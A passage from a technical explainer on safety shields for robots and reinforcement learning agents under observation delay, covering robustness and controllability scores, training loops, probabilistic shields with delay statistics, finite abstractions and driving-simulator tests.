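paths, where |A_env| is the largest number of reactions open to the environment. With 25 robot actions, four reactions and three steps of delay, that is up to a million paths per state. Storing fewer pending actions does not reduce this number, because the average must then include every possible value of the forgotten ones. Engineers do this work before the system starts. In their conference poster, Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe the finished shield as a look-up table that adds negligible computation during operation.

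### How far the scores can differ

Both scores are meant to indicate how much room the agent has left, but Cano Córdoba proves that neither limits the other. A state can tolerate any delay and still be close to danger. In his example game, the environment has only one possible reaction in each state, so the agent loses no information to delay, but a single wrong action can end the game.

The opposite case, in which the agent is far from danger but cannot tolerate the delay, takes a longer construction. The environment chooses one of two parallel tracks, and at the end of the tracks, the action that is safe on one is fatal on the other. If the observation of the choice arrives too late, the agent has to guess, although the nearest unsafe state is more than d steps away. Cano Córdoba then inserts stages before the unsafe states. In each stage, the environment picks one of several states, each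 with a different wrong action that only an agent without delay can be sure to avoid. Each round of insertions puts the unsafe states at least one step further away without increasing the delay the agent can tolerate.

In a simpler game with the same result, a corridor of n steps leads into the heads-or-tails guessing game, which the agent can win only without delay. The corridor's entrance has a controllability value of 0, but its robustness value grows with n without limit. Maximising robustness therefore does not guarantee any particular controllability, and the same is true in reverse.

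### The treasure-collecting robot

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested both scores in a larger version of the robot-and-child game, in a room with four dead ends. Each time the robot collects a treasure, it earns one point and a new treasure appears at a random position. The child chases the robot with some randomness and moves one cell at a time, while the robot can move up to two cells, or three in an L shape. Each play lasted 2,000 steps, and each figure below is an average over 100 plays. The thesis later added the results for a pre-shield.

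| | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, robustness | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Score, controllability | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Score, pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Interventions, robustness | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, controllability | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |
| Interventions, pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |

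With the robustness rule, three steps of delay lowered the robot's score by 37% and raised the number of interventions by 34%. With the controllability rule, the score fell by 33% and interventions rose by 44%. Under both rules, the first step of delay lowered the score the most.

The robustness and controllability rules chose the same replacement in most states, which explains their similar results. Controllability led to 6% to 11% fewer interventions at delays of 0, 1 and 2, but had no advantage at a delay of 3. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how much the results varied between plays, so these differences could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that robustness, which takes less computation, is an adequate substitute for controllability in this game.

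The cutoff may explain why controllability lost its advantage. Every action that a shield for delay d permits leads only to states with a controllability value of at least d. If the cutoff is also d, all permitted actions get the same score. Cano Córdoba and colleagues report a cutoff of 3 for their timing tests. If they used it here too, the controllability rule could not distinguish between permitted actions at a delay of 3, yet the shield intervened about as often as with robustness. A designer using this score should set the cutoff above the shield's delay.

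The experiment did not include a post-shield that picks safe actions at random, so it can't show how much either rule improves on a random choice. The closest comparison is the pre-shield, which lets the robot choose among the safe actions itself. The pre-shield counts as intervening at each step where the robot's preferred action is not one of the safe ones. As in the cruise-control test, fewer interventions did not mean better performance. The post-shields intervened 23% to 36% less often than the pre-shield, but the robot collected fewer treasures with them at every delay.

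## Training a learning agent behind a delayed shield

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward and a new observation after each action, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. To learn which actions lead to high reward, it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

A delayed shield can keep this exploration safe. But the delay also makes the learning problem itself harder, with or without a shield.

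### Why the last reading is not enough for a learner

Standard learning algorithms assume that the task is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

When a learner sees only an old state, the result of its next action depends on more than that state and the action. In the gap game with one step of delay, a reading of 4 means a true gap of 2 or 3 after an advance but 4 or 5 after a retreat, so the same next action can have quite different results. The learner can only average over the two cases, and that average shifts whenever its behaviour changes. According to Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021), delays often degrade learning so much that algorithms fail to learn anything substantial.

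Adding the pending actions to the learner's input solves this problem. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) reduces a Markov decision process with constant or random delays to one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. If the delay is constant, the enlarged state is the information state, so the learner and the shield need the same input.

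Random delays require one more item, the number of steps since the last new state arrived, because it affects when the next one will arrive. *Minimax Optimal Strategy for Delayed Observations in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Jamieson, 2026) adds this item. Buffering early observations makes it unnecessary.

Some learners use a recurrent neural network instead, which carries a learned summary of the past from step to step. Alves Neto (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* that designers then don't have to choose the history length by hand, but that training takes more memory and computation. The shield still needs its own exact record of the pending actions, since a learned summary may omit one of them.

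### The cost of the larger input

The learner's state space grows as fast as the delayed game's. In the gap game, five steps of delay turn 20 gaps into 640 information states. A learner that treated these states as unrelated would have to visit each one many times.

Lee and Jamieson show that a learner can learn from far less data. It already knows how the queue of pending actions changes, so it only has to learn what happens when the oldest action takes effect in the last observed state. Each observation of this can improve its estimates for every queue that begins with the same action.

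They measure the cost of learning by the regret, which is the total reward the learner loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. For S states, A actions, K episodes of H steps each and a maximum delay of D steps, their algorithm's regret is at most about

H · √(D · S · A · K),

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a smaller term. The best possible bound without delay is H · √(S · A · K), so delay adds a factor of √D. To keep the average regret per episode the same, a learner needs about twice as many episodes if the delay doubles. Lee and Jamieson also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in general. The best earlier bound grew with D to the power of 5/2.

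The effect of delay also levels off. If B is the largest number of states that can follow any state and action, the factor D in the bound becomes the smaller of D and B. In the gap game, B is 2, so the bound stops growing once the delay reaches two steps.

The regret in this result is measured against the best policy under the same delay, so it leaves out any reward that the delay makes unattainable. The algorithm reduces the amount of data needed, but its computing time still grows exponentially with the delay. A fast general method is unlikely, because Lee and Jamieson cite a proof that approximating the value of the best plan for an agent that receives no observations is NP-hard, even when all probabilities are known.

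The paper does not discuss shields, but its general theorem should cover a fixed shield. The theorem only requires the learner to know in advance how the queue changes, and a fixed shield replaces actions according to a known rule.

### The training loop

Training behind a delayed shield repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program empties the queue and loads d opening actions that the shield permits. Actions left over from the previous episode would describe movements that never happened in this one.
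2. When the observation from d steps ago arrives, the program combines it with the queue and looks up the permitted actions for this information state.
3. The learner receives the same information state and chooses an action, subject to the pre-shield's list, which training software calls a mask, or to the post-shield's correction. Random exploratory actions go through the same check.
4. The program sends the resulting action to the environment and adds that action to the queue. The oldest action leaves the queue when its result arrives.
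5. When a reward arrives, the program matches it to the action that earned it, and the learner updates its policy.

Existing software covers part of this loop. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that wraps a shield around a standard training environment. The user supplies a function that translates each observation into a state of the shield's model, and the wrapper produces the mask or the replacement. TempestPy looks up only the current observation, so a delayed version would also have to keep the queue and include it in the lookup.

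To support a delayed shield, TempestPy would also need to handle empty lists of permitted actions differently. If no action meets the risk limit, it permits the least risky ones. A correct delayed shield never leads to an information state without a permitted action, so an empty list during training means that the model, the delay bound or the queue is wrong. The program should report this error, because continuing with the least risky action could hide it.

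### When the queue records the wrong action

If the program records the learner's proposal in the queue instead of the post-shield's replacement, the only effect in the basic gap game is that the shield becomes too strict. The shield replaces advances with retreats, so a queue that still lists the advance makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The same mistake can cause a collision if the shield sometimes has to replace a retreat. Suppose the robot must also stay within 5 of the person, and readings arrive one step late. The shield then lets the robot advance only if every predicted gap is at least 3, and retreat only if every predicted gap is at most 4. At least one action is always permitted.

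At step 1, the reading is 4 and a retreat is pending, so the gap is now 4 or 5. The learner proposes another retreat, which could widen the gap to 6, and the shield replaces it with an advance. Suppose the true gap was 4 and the person also steps closer, which leaves a gap of 2. At step 2, the new reading is 4, and the two possible records lead to opposite decisions:

| | Executed action recorded | Proposed action recorded |
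|---|---|---|
| Pending action | advance | retreat |
| Predicted gaps | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Permitted action | retreat | advance |

The table of permitted actions is correct, but with the wrong record, the program looks up the wrong row. The robot then advances to a gap of 1, and the person's next step causes a collision. The learner cannot prevent this by proposing a retreat, because the shield would replace it with an advance.

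A pre-shield avoids this error as long as nothing changes the action after the learner chooses it. If a motor controller can override commands, for example, it has to report the action it executed.

### Matching late rewards to actions

A post-shield can also cause the learner to credit a reward to the wrong action. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the shield's action instead of the one the learner proposed. Otherwise, if a robot proposes to advance and the shield makes it retreat, the robot would learn the value of retreating as if it were the value of advancing.

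With delay, the training program also has to credit each reward to the right action. Suppose the delay is two steps and each reward arrives together with the state that the action led to. The reward for the action at step 10 then arrives at step 13, just after the robot takes its action at step 12. An ordinary training program would credit the action at step 12. If the robot picked up a package at step 10 and then drove away, the learner would be rewarded for driving away.

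The program can wait for each reward and then store it with the information state and executed action of the step that produced it. Alternatively, it can count each reward on arrival, provided that the learner's input includes the queue. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht show that the second method is valid if the rewards are discounted properly. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step until it is counted. A constant delay of d steps multiplies all rewards by the same γᵈ, so the best policy stays the same. With random delays, the program has to correct each reward for its own delay.

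The last rewards of an episode arrive after its final action, so in the learning procedure of *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023), the environment sends all outstanding states and rewards once the episode is over. A program that resets the environment right after the final action would lose them, including any reward for completing the task.

### Safety during training and good performance

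The shield keeps even an untrained agent safe, but it contains no information about the task, so in the basic gap game it would let the agent retreat forever.

Könighofer and colleagues point out that learning algorithms that converge in a Markov decision process also converge behind a shield, as long as the shield's rules stay fixed. Under delay, this argument applies only if the learner sees the information state. A learner that sees only the last reading is equally safe behind the shield, but may never find a good policy. Switching shields during training, for example when the network slows down, changes the problem the learner is trying to solve.

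Even a learner that converges can only find the best policy that the shield permits. Suppose the robot in the gap game earns a reward for handing a tool to a person who stands still, and must come within 3 of them to do so. With d steps of delay, it may advance only from a true gap of at least 3 + d, so the closest it can get is 2 + d. It can complete the task with one step of delay, but with two it never receives the reward, however long it trains.

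A strict shield can also leave the learner with little to explore. In the 4-by-4 room with a robot and a child, one step of delay removed almost half of the permitted actions. Where only one action remains, the learner cannot find out whether another would have been better.

Könighofer and colleagues tested shields of varying strictness, without delay, on a simulated drone that delivered packages between buildings in gusty wind. Under the strictest shield, which allowed no risk of a crash within 20 steps, the drone learned to take a long detour, which lowered its final reward. With shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5%, it learned faster and earned more reward than with the strictest shield or no shield. A shield can help an agent learn by preventing useless crashes, but this benefit can disappear if the shield also blocks the best routes. Delay makes a shield stricter in a different way,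 so the effect may be larger or smaller.

The shield has to stay in place after training. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that an agent that keeps exploring may still violate the safety rule, and that its rewards may not reflect safety. An agent trained behind a shield may also have had no reason to learn which actions are dangerous.

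### Learning to predict the present state

Other methods deal with delay by estimating the current state, but they don't guarantee safety. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that maintains a probability estimate of the current state and updates it as observations arrive, even out of order. The paper adds this to Dreamer, which learns a model of the environment and uses it to train the agent. The agent consistently outperformed earlier methods designed for delays and coped with delay distributions it hadn't been trained on. Giving a learner a stack of past observations was not reliable enough.

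*Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies teams of agents that receive information about different teammates and objects with different delays. Standard methods performed much worse under delay. In some tests, teams with the added compensation performed as well as they did without delay.

An agent with good predictions can still have rare accidents. Suppose the person in the gap game has a 10% chance of stepping closer in each step. If the delay is two steps, the reading is 6 and two advances are pending, the current gap is 4 with a probability of 81%, 3 with 18% and 2 with 1%. Another advance causes an immediate collision only if the gap is 2 and the person steps closer again, a 0.1% chance. If an advance earns 1 point, a learner that considers only this step will advance unless the penalty for a collision exceeds 1,000 points, whereas a shield forbids the advance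 whatever the rewards are.

Designers can let the learner choose actions using its best estimate of the current state, while the shield checks each action against every possible state.

### Experiments so far

Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that trained an agent behind a delay-resilient shield, although one may have appeared elsewhere. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields on a robot programmed to collect treasure and on a driving simulator's standard driving agent, which they modified to drive more recklessly. Narasimhan and colleagues shielded networked robots whose controllers they had trained beforehand.

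The closest evidence comes from agents that can observe only part of the current state. *Compositional shield synthesis* describes how such agents train behind shields that track every state the system could be in. Giving the learner this set of possible states can speed up training, because the set summarises the agent's history. The shield also makes episodes longer, which helps when rewards are rare. Under delay, the predicted state set could give the learner a similar summary, but this remains untested.

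How well an agent can learn under the shield's restrictions is still an open question. The treasure-collecting robot scored less with each added step of delay, but it followed a fixed program. A learner might find routes on which the shield rarely interferes. Researchers could test this directly by training the same learner at several delays, with and without the pending actions in its input. This would separate the reward lost to a stricter shield from the reward lost to missing information.

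## Using delay statistics to accept a small, bounded risk

A shield built for the maximum delay treats every observation as if it had arrived as late as possible. On a wireless link, delays that long may be rare, yet the shield restricts the robot all the time. If engineers know how likely each delay is, they can calculate the probability of an accident and accept it if it is small.

Narasimhan and colleagues developed this method for robots whose controller, a program or a human driver, sends commands over a wireless link. The shield runs on the robot, so it can use timestamps to determine how old the observation behind each command is. To compute the shield, engineers need a Markov decision process that describes the robot and its surroundings without delay, and the probability of each change in delay from one step to the next, up to a known maximum delay. The controller can ignore the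 delay.

### A model that includes the delay

The Delayed Communication MDP, or DC-MDP, combines these two ingredients. Let τ be the maximum delay and k the current one. The state at time t is

(s_{t−k}, (a_{t−k}, …, a_{t−1}, φ, …, φ), k).

It consists of the last known state, a buffer with the actions executed since then, and the current delay. The placeholder φ fills the buffer up to length τ. In each step, the delay can change in three ways:

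1. No command arrives. The last known state stays the same, the delay grows by 1, and the latest action joins the buffer.
2. A command based on the current state arrives. The delay falls to 0 and the buffer empties.
3. A command based on an older state arrives, though one newer than the last known state. The new delay is between 1 and k.

Suppose again that the person in the gap game has a 10% chance of stepping closer in each step. The delay is 1, the last known gap is 6, an advance is pending, and the robot now retreats. From a delay of 1, the link moves to a delay of 2 with a probability of 20%, stays at 1 with 30%, and recovers to 0 with 50%. The DC-MDP then has these next states:

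| New delay | Last known gap | Pending actions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | advance, retreat | 0.2 |
| 1 | 5 | retreat | 0.27 |
| 1 | 4 | retreat | 0.03 |
| 0 | 6 | none | 0.405 |
| 0 | 5 | none | 0.09 |
| 0 | 4 | none | 0.005 |

Each entry multiplies the probability of the new delay by the probability of the movements that the new observation reveals.

The number of states is at most

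|S| · (|Act| + 1)^τ · (τ + 1),

where |S| and |Act| are the numbers of states and actions in the model without delay. For the car-following simulation of Narasimhan and colleagues, with 484 states, five actions and a maximum delay of three steps, this gives 484 · 6³ · 4 = 418,176. The real number is much smaller, because the delay already determines how many placeholders the buffer contains. Counting only the possible buffers gives 484 · (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) = 75,504, which is exactly the number they report. That is only a quarter more than the 60,500 states for a constant delay of three steps.

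### A threshold for single actions

Let Q(x, a) be the probability of staying safe forever if the robot takes action a in state x and then acts as safely as possible. The ε-shield permits every action for which Q(x, a) is at least ε. If no action reaches ε, it permits only the safest action or actions.

In the previous section's example, with a last known gap of 6 and two pending advances, another advance carried a 0.1% risk of a collision. Q is therefore 0.999 for advancing and 1 for retreating. A shield with ε = 0.99 permits the advance, but one with ε = 1 forbids it, as a worst-case shield would.

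The threshold limits the risk of one decision. A robot that takes the same 0.1% risk 1,000 times has only a 37% chance of avoiding a collision.

Cano Córdoba shows in his Example 3.2 that the total risk can come arbitrarily close to certainty even when the threshold for single actions is strict. With numbers added, the example works as follows. A robot chooses between two actions. Action a causes a crash with a probability of 5% and otherwise returns the robot to the same choice. Action b causes a crash with a probability of 1% and otherwise takes the robot to a place where it is safe forever. A robot that takes a once and then b stays safe with a probability of 0.95 · 0.99 = 94.05%, so a shield with ε = 0.94 permits a. It also permits a every time the robot comes back. If the robot picks a with probability p each time, it stays safe forever with probability

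0.99 · (1 − p) / (1 − 0.95p).

| Probability p of choosing a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying safe | 99% | 94.3% | 68.3% | 16.6% | 0% |

Cano Córdoba's own shields use a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest one available. If the safest action has a 75% chance of staying safe, a relative threshold of 0.6 permits any action with at least a 45% chance, while an absolute threshold of 0.6 requires at least 60%. Both kinds of threshold fail in the example.

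### Raising the threshold until the whole system is safe enough

Narasimhan and colleagues therefore check the total probability as well. Their Algorithm 1 takes a required safety probability δ from the designer and tries ε = 0, η, 2η and so on up to 1, where η is a small increment. For each value, it computes the probability that the shielded controller stays safe forever, averaged over the possible start states. It stops at the first ε for which this probability reaches δ.

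Suppose δ is 0.9, η is 0.01, and the robot in the example always prefers a. For every ε up to 0.94, the shield permits a and the robot eventually crashes. At ε = 0.95, the shield blocks a, the robot takes b, and the total rises from 0 to 99%.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, the algorithm always finds a suitable shield if δ is no higher than the best achievable safety probability. Raising ε only removes actions, so the worst behaviour the shield permits never becomes more dangerous. At ε = 1, only the safest actions remain, and the robot reaches the best achievable safety probability. If the controller is unknown, for example because a human is driving, the algorithm checks the most dangerous behaviour the shield permits.

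Because δ applies to the average over the start states, that average can hide one dangerous start among many safe ones. If the algorithm assumes a known controller, the shield must choose replacement actions during operation by the same rule used in the calculation.

In a finite model, a robot that keeps returning to a risky action will eventually crash with probability 1, however small the risk. Its probability of staying safe forever can therefore reach a δ above 0 only if it has some chance of settling into behaviour with no risk at all. If the controller in the gap game keeps returning to the 0.1% advance, its total safety probability is 0 for every ε up to 0.99. With steps of 0.01, the search then ends at ε = 1, and using delay statistics is no better than demanding certainty. A designer who wants to accept a small risk in an endless task has to set a time limit, such as a 99% chance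 of no collision in an eight-hour shift, and compute all the probabilities for that period.

Narasimhan and colleagues extend the theorem to rules with a goal, such as "avoid collisions until you reach the exit". The argument about ε = 1 can fail for these rules. If waiting has no penalty, it has the same Q as moving, because the robot can still reach the exit later. The shield then permits both, so a controller could wait forever and never reach the exit. Algorithm 1 as printed would then finish its search without success and return its initial shield, which permits every action. A program should report an error instead.

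### Keeping a budget of risk

Another way to limit the total risk is to track how much the agent has already taken. Most probabilistic shields don't do this. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave past risk out of their shield to keep the computation manageable.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds the remaining risk budget to the state. When the agent acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its unavoidable risk. These constraints keep the total risk within the initial budget, whatever the agent does.

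With a budget of 10%, the robot in Cano Córdoba's example can take a once. This uses up the 5% risk of a crash and leaves a budget q for the other 95% of cases, where 0.05 + 0.95q ≤ 0.1, so q is at most 5.3%. Taking a again would need at least 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.01 = 5.95%, so the robot now has to take b. (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also allow random mixtures of actions, which this calculation leaves out.)

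*RECREG* (2026) instead assigns a risk budget to each time step and proves that total risk stays within a limit if the budgets sum to no more than that limit and a backup policy meets the same limit from every start state. Neither paper deals with delay, but a DC-MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process, so both methods should apply to it, though they would add even more states.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also warn that value iteration, the usual way to compute these probabilities, underestimates the risk if it stops too early. The method improves an estimate round by round, and Narasimhan and colleagues stop when no probability changes by more than one in a million per round. Suppose a robot has an unavoidable one-in-ten-million risk of crashing at each step. If the estimate starts at zero, the first round changes it by less than the limit, so the computation stops with a risk estimate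 near zero, although the robot is certain to crash eventually. Other versions of value iteration avoid this error by computing an upper bound on the risk.

### Collisions that no observation shows

The guarantee also depends on how the model defines an accident. A state of the DC-MDP is unsafe if its last known state is unsafe. But when the delay falls, the last known state jumps forward by several steps, and the states in between never appear as last known states.

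This can hide a collision in the gap game:

| Step | True gap | Delay | Last known gap | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | advances | steps closer |
| 11 | 0 (collision) | 1 | 2 | retreats | stands still |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | retreats | stands still |
| 13 | 2 | 0 | 2 | | |

The last known state jumps from step 10 to step 13, and both show a gap of 2. The DC-MDP's probability of a gap of 2 at step 13 includes this sequence, with its collision at step 11, but the sequence counts as safe in the DC-MDP. Theorem 1 is still correct about unsafe states of the DC-MDP, but reaching one is not the same event as a real collision.

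The designer can fix this by making unsafe states absorbing in the original model, so that the system can never leave them. Every state after a collision is then unsafe, and because the last known state is never more than τ steps old, the collision appears in the DC-MDP within τ steps. Collisions that did not happen never appear in it, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state is the same in both models. If the guarantee covers a limited period, the calculation has to continue for τ steps after the end of that period to include collisions in its last few steps.

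The designer has to make this change before adding the delay. Making the unsafe states of the DC-MDP absorbing does not help, because a sequence that skips the collision never enters them. Narasimhan and colleagues' definitions do not require absorbing states.

Constant delay does not cause this problem, because the last known state moves forward exactly one step at a time. The error can only make the shield for random delay look safer than it is. Its size depends on how long a violation lasts. Two cars that get too close usually stay too close for several steps, so a later observation will probably show the violation. A robot and an obstacle on a grid may share a cell for only a single step, which the observations may miss.

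With absorbing states, the calculation also includes collisions that may already have happened. If the pending actions have a 6% risk of collision, no new action can reach the safety threshold ε = 0.95, and the shield permits only the safest one until newer information arrives. A relative threshold avoids this because the 6% risk lowers every action's safety probability by the same factor.

### Tests in simulation

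Narasimhan and colleagues tested their shields in two simulations with maximum delays of zero to three steps. In the tests with random delay, the delay was usually zero.

In the gridworld, a robot had 50 steps to cross an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite corner without hitting a moving obstacle. Reaching the goal counted as a win, a collision as a loss and anything else as a draw. The controller had learned the task through tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every combination of state and action.

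In the car-following test, a car had to stay at least 5 metres behind a leader for 100 seconds. The leader could accelerate or brake at up to 0.2 m/s², and the follower at up to 0.5 m/s². The follower used a controller trained beforehand with reinforcement learning, which rewarded distance travelled and discouraged collisions.

Longer constant delays made both robots more cautious. The gridworld robot won less often and drew more often, and the car kept a greater distance. Raising the required safety probability had a similar effect and also reduced the number of losses.

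For a maximum delay of three steps, the researchers compared a shield that used the delay statistics with one that assumed a constant delay of three. With the statistics, the robot had a safety probability above 95% from more starting positions. It also won more games and drew fewer, and the car followed more closely.

The shield for random delay has two advantages in this comparison. It uses the delay probabilities, and it uses each observation as soon as it arrives, while the other shield always works with data from three steps ago. A worst-case shield can also use fresh observations, without any statistics. The experiments did not include one, so they cannot show how much of the improvement comes from accepting a risk. If the unsafe states were not absorbing, collisions that the model skipped may also have contributed to the improvement.

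The preprint of the same work, *Safe Networked Robotics via Formal Verification* (Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali, 2023), lists the cost of computing the shields:

| Test and delay | States | Time | Size of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following, no delay | 484 | 0.015 s | 12 KB |
| Car-following, constant 3 | 60,500 | 2.2 s | 1,978 KB |
| Car-following, random up to 3 | 75,504 | 34 s | 2,645 KB |
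| Gridworld, no delay | 8,192 | 1.7 s | 440 KB |
| Gridworld, constant 3 | 1,024,000 | 24 min | 36,210 KB |
| Gridworld, random up to 3 | 1,277,952 | 66 min | 48,546 KB |

Random delay increased the computing time by a factor of 16 for the cars and 2.8 for the gridworld, much more than it increased the number of states, probably because each state has more possible successors. These times cover only the calculation of safety probabilities for all actions. The search for ε takes additional time because it needs another calculation for every value it tries. Engineers do all of this before the robot starts, and even the largest shield takes up less than 50 MB.

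### Two model cars on public Wi-Fi

The hardware test used two F1/10 cars, which are one-tenth-scale race cars. The follower scanned its surroundings with a laser rangefinder and sent the measurements over the university's public Wi-Fi to a server, which estimated the distance to the leader and sent back a speed command. The controller, which was not trained, calculated the command that would make the follower catch up to the leader fastest, while the shield had to keep the cars at least 0.2 metres apart.

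The researchers estimated the delay probabilities from several recordings of Wi-Fi latency, divided into three 100 ms bins. They assumed a range of possible speeds for the leader.

Without a shield, the follower came closer than 0.2 metres. With either shield it kept the required distance in the recorded runs. In one run, the average distance was below 1.25 metres during the first ten seconds, when the delay was under 100 ms, and rose to around 1.5 metres when the delay reached about 200 ms. With constant delay, the shield did not intervene at distances above roughly 2.25 metres.

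The car followed more closely with the shield for random delay than with the shield for constant delay (Wilcoxon test, p < 0.001). If the test treated successive measurements from the same run as independent, this p-value overstates the evidence, because the distance changes little from one moment to the next.

For this test, Narasimhan and colleagues set ε directly to 0.95. As Cano Córdoba's example shows, that does not mean the car had a 95% chance of staying safe overall. The test shows that the shield runs on a real robot over a busy network, but confirming a particular probability of failure would take many more trials.

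### When the network's statistics change

The calculated safety probability is valid only for the delay probabilities in the model. Suppose a manoeuvre is dangerous only if three commands in a row fail to arrive. If each command has a 10% chance of failing to arrive, all three fail in 0.1% of attempts. If a busier network raises that chance to 30%, all three fail in 2.7% of attempts. The shield still permits the manoeuvre, because its table contains the old numbers. If the delay exceeds τ, the table has no entry, and the robot needs a separate fallback.

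Even a stable network may not fit the model. The DC-MDP assumes that the next delay depends only on the current one, but a delay on a quiet network is more likely to pass quickly than the same delay during heavy traffic. Engineers can include the traffic level in the state if the robot can observe it. The model also treats the delay as independent of the robot's surroundings. A robot that drives behind a metal shelf may lose its connection and its view of approaching people at the same time, which makes an accident more likely than if the two losses were independent.

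Other methods for unreliable links make similar assumptions. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints*, Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei (2025) compute controllers for linear systems with a constant delay and random message loss, and bound the probability of staying safe. They model losses on each channel as independent random events, which excludes long bursts during congestion.

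Engineers can account for uncertainty in the statistics by giving each probability a range. Brorholt and colleagues describe an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst value and blocks the action, while an optimistic one permits it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a chosen level of confidence, every action its robust shield permits also meets the threshold in the true environment. This guarantee applies to each action separately, so it does not limit the total risk.

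Both papers assume the true probabilities stay fixed. Their ranges cover the error from having too few measurements, and they narrow with more data. To prepare for a changing network, engineers would have to widen the ranges to include the worst conditions they expect, which would make the shield stricter again.

Narasimhan and colleagues report no test in which the network's statistics changed after they had computed the shield. A robot could monitor its delays and, when they no longer match the model, switch to the shield for constant maximum delay, which needs no statistics. If it switches too late, the more permissive shield may already have let it into a state from which the stricter one cannot guarantee safety.

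## From a continuous vehicle to a finite game, and the driving tests

A real car can have any position and speed within a range, but the algorithms for safety games need a finite graph. Engineers therefore compute the shield from a finite model of the car and its surroundings, called an abstraction. The guarantee holds for the real car only if the model includes everything that can happen.

### Building the finite model

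To build an abstraction, engineers divide positions and speeds into cells, and each cell becomes a state of the game. For each cell and action, they work out which cells the system could be in one step later. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) compute a region certain to contain every possible next state and list every cell it touches. Disturbances and measurement errors make the region larger.

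Let F(q, a) be the cells that the model lists as successors of cell q under action a. The model must satisfy this condition for every q and a:

if x lies in q, and x′ can follow x under a, then the cell that contains x′ is in F(q, a).

An unnecessary successor can only make the shield stricter, because it gives the environment player one more reaction, but a missing successor can invalidate the guarantee, because the solver never checked what happens there. *Abstractions for Symbolic Controller Synthesis are Composable* (2018) explains that if the model meets the condition, a controller that enforces a rule in the finite model can also enforce it in the continuous system, up to an error that depends on cell size. With the method of Reissig and colleagues, the only state information the running controller needs is which cell the system is in.

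A cell must count as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe. The check must also cover the time between steps, since a fast car can hit something between two samples.

A sound model often needs several successor states where physics allows only one. Suppose a car coasts at 10 m/s, and the model uses time steps of 0.5 seconds and rounds positions to the nearest 2 metres and speeds to the nearest 1 m/s. A reading of 40 metres from a crossing then means the true distance is between 39 and 41 metres, and a reading of 10 m/s means the true speed is between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s.

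| Steps of coasting | Possible true distance | Cells in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.75 to 36.25 m | 34, 36 |
| 2 | 28.5 to 31.5 m | 28, 30, 32 |
| 3 | 23.25 to 26.75 m | 22, 24, 26, 28 |

The model starts each step from whole cells, so its uncertainty grows faster than the real uncertainty. After three steps, its cells cover 8 metres, although the true distance lies within a 3.5-metre range. Without delay, a new reading would narrow the set of cells at every step, but with a three-step delay the shield must choose an action that is safe for all four cells, even though the car's actions are known exactly.

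A model that rounds to a single successor avoids this growth but can be wrong. A car coasting at 1 m/s covers half a metre per step, which rounds back to its starting cell, so in the model it never reaches the crossing.

Other work builds the delay into the abstraction. *Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems via Feedback Refinement Relation* (2020) constructs finite models of systems with time delays. *Symbolic Abstractions of Networked Control Systems* (2014) constructs them for controllers on a network, where a message's delay need not be a whole number of sampling periods.

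### Two scenarios in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their delayed shields on the reckless driving agent in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The shields chose replacement actions by robustness score.

In the intersection scenario, the agent's car and another car approach a crossing without traffic control, and the shield receives late observations of the other car. The game has four variables. Each car has a distance to the crossing, from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2, and a speed, from 0 to 20 m/s in steps of 1. With 51 distances and 21 speeds per car, the game without delay has (51 · 21)² = 1,147,041 states. In each step of 0.5 seconds, each car accelerates, brakes or coasts, and its distance p and speed v change as follows:

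p′ = p − v · Δt − ½ · a · Δt²

v′ = v + a · Δt

Here Δt is 0.5 seconds and a is 2, −2 or 0 m/s².

The pedestrian scenario uses the same model of the agent's car, but the environment controls a pedestrian who can move 1 metre per step in any direction. A state is unsafe if the car drives faster than 2 m/s while the pedestrian is less than 5 metres away and closer to the crosswalk than the car is.

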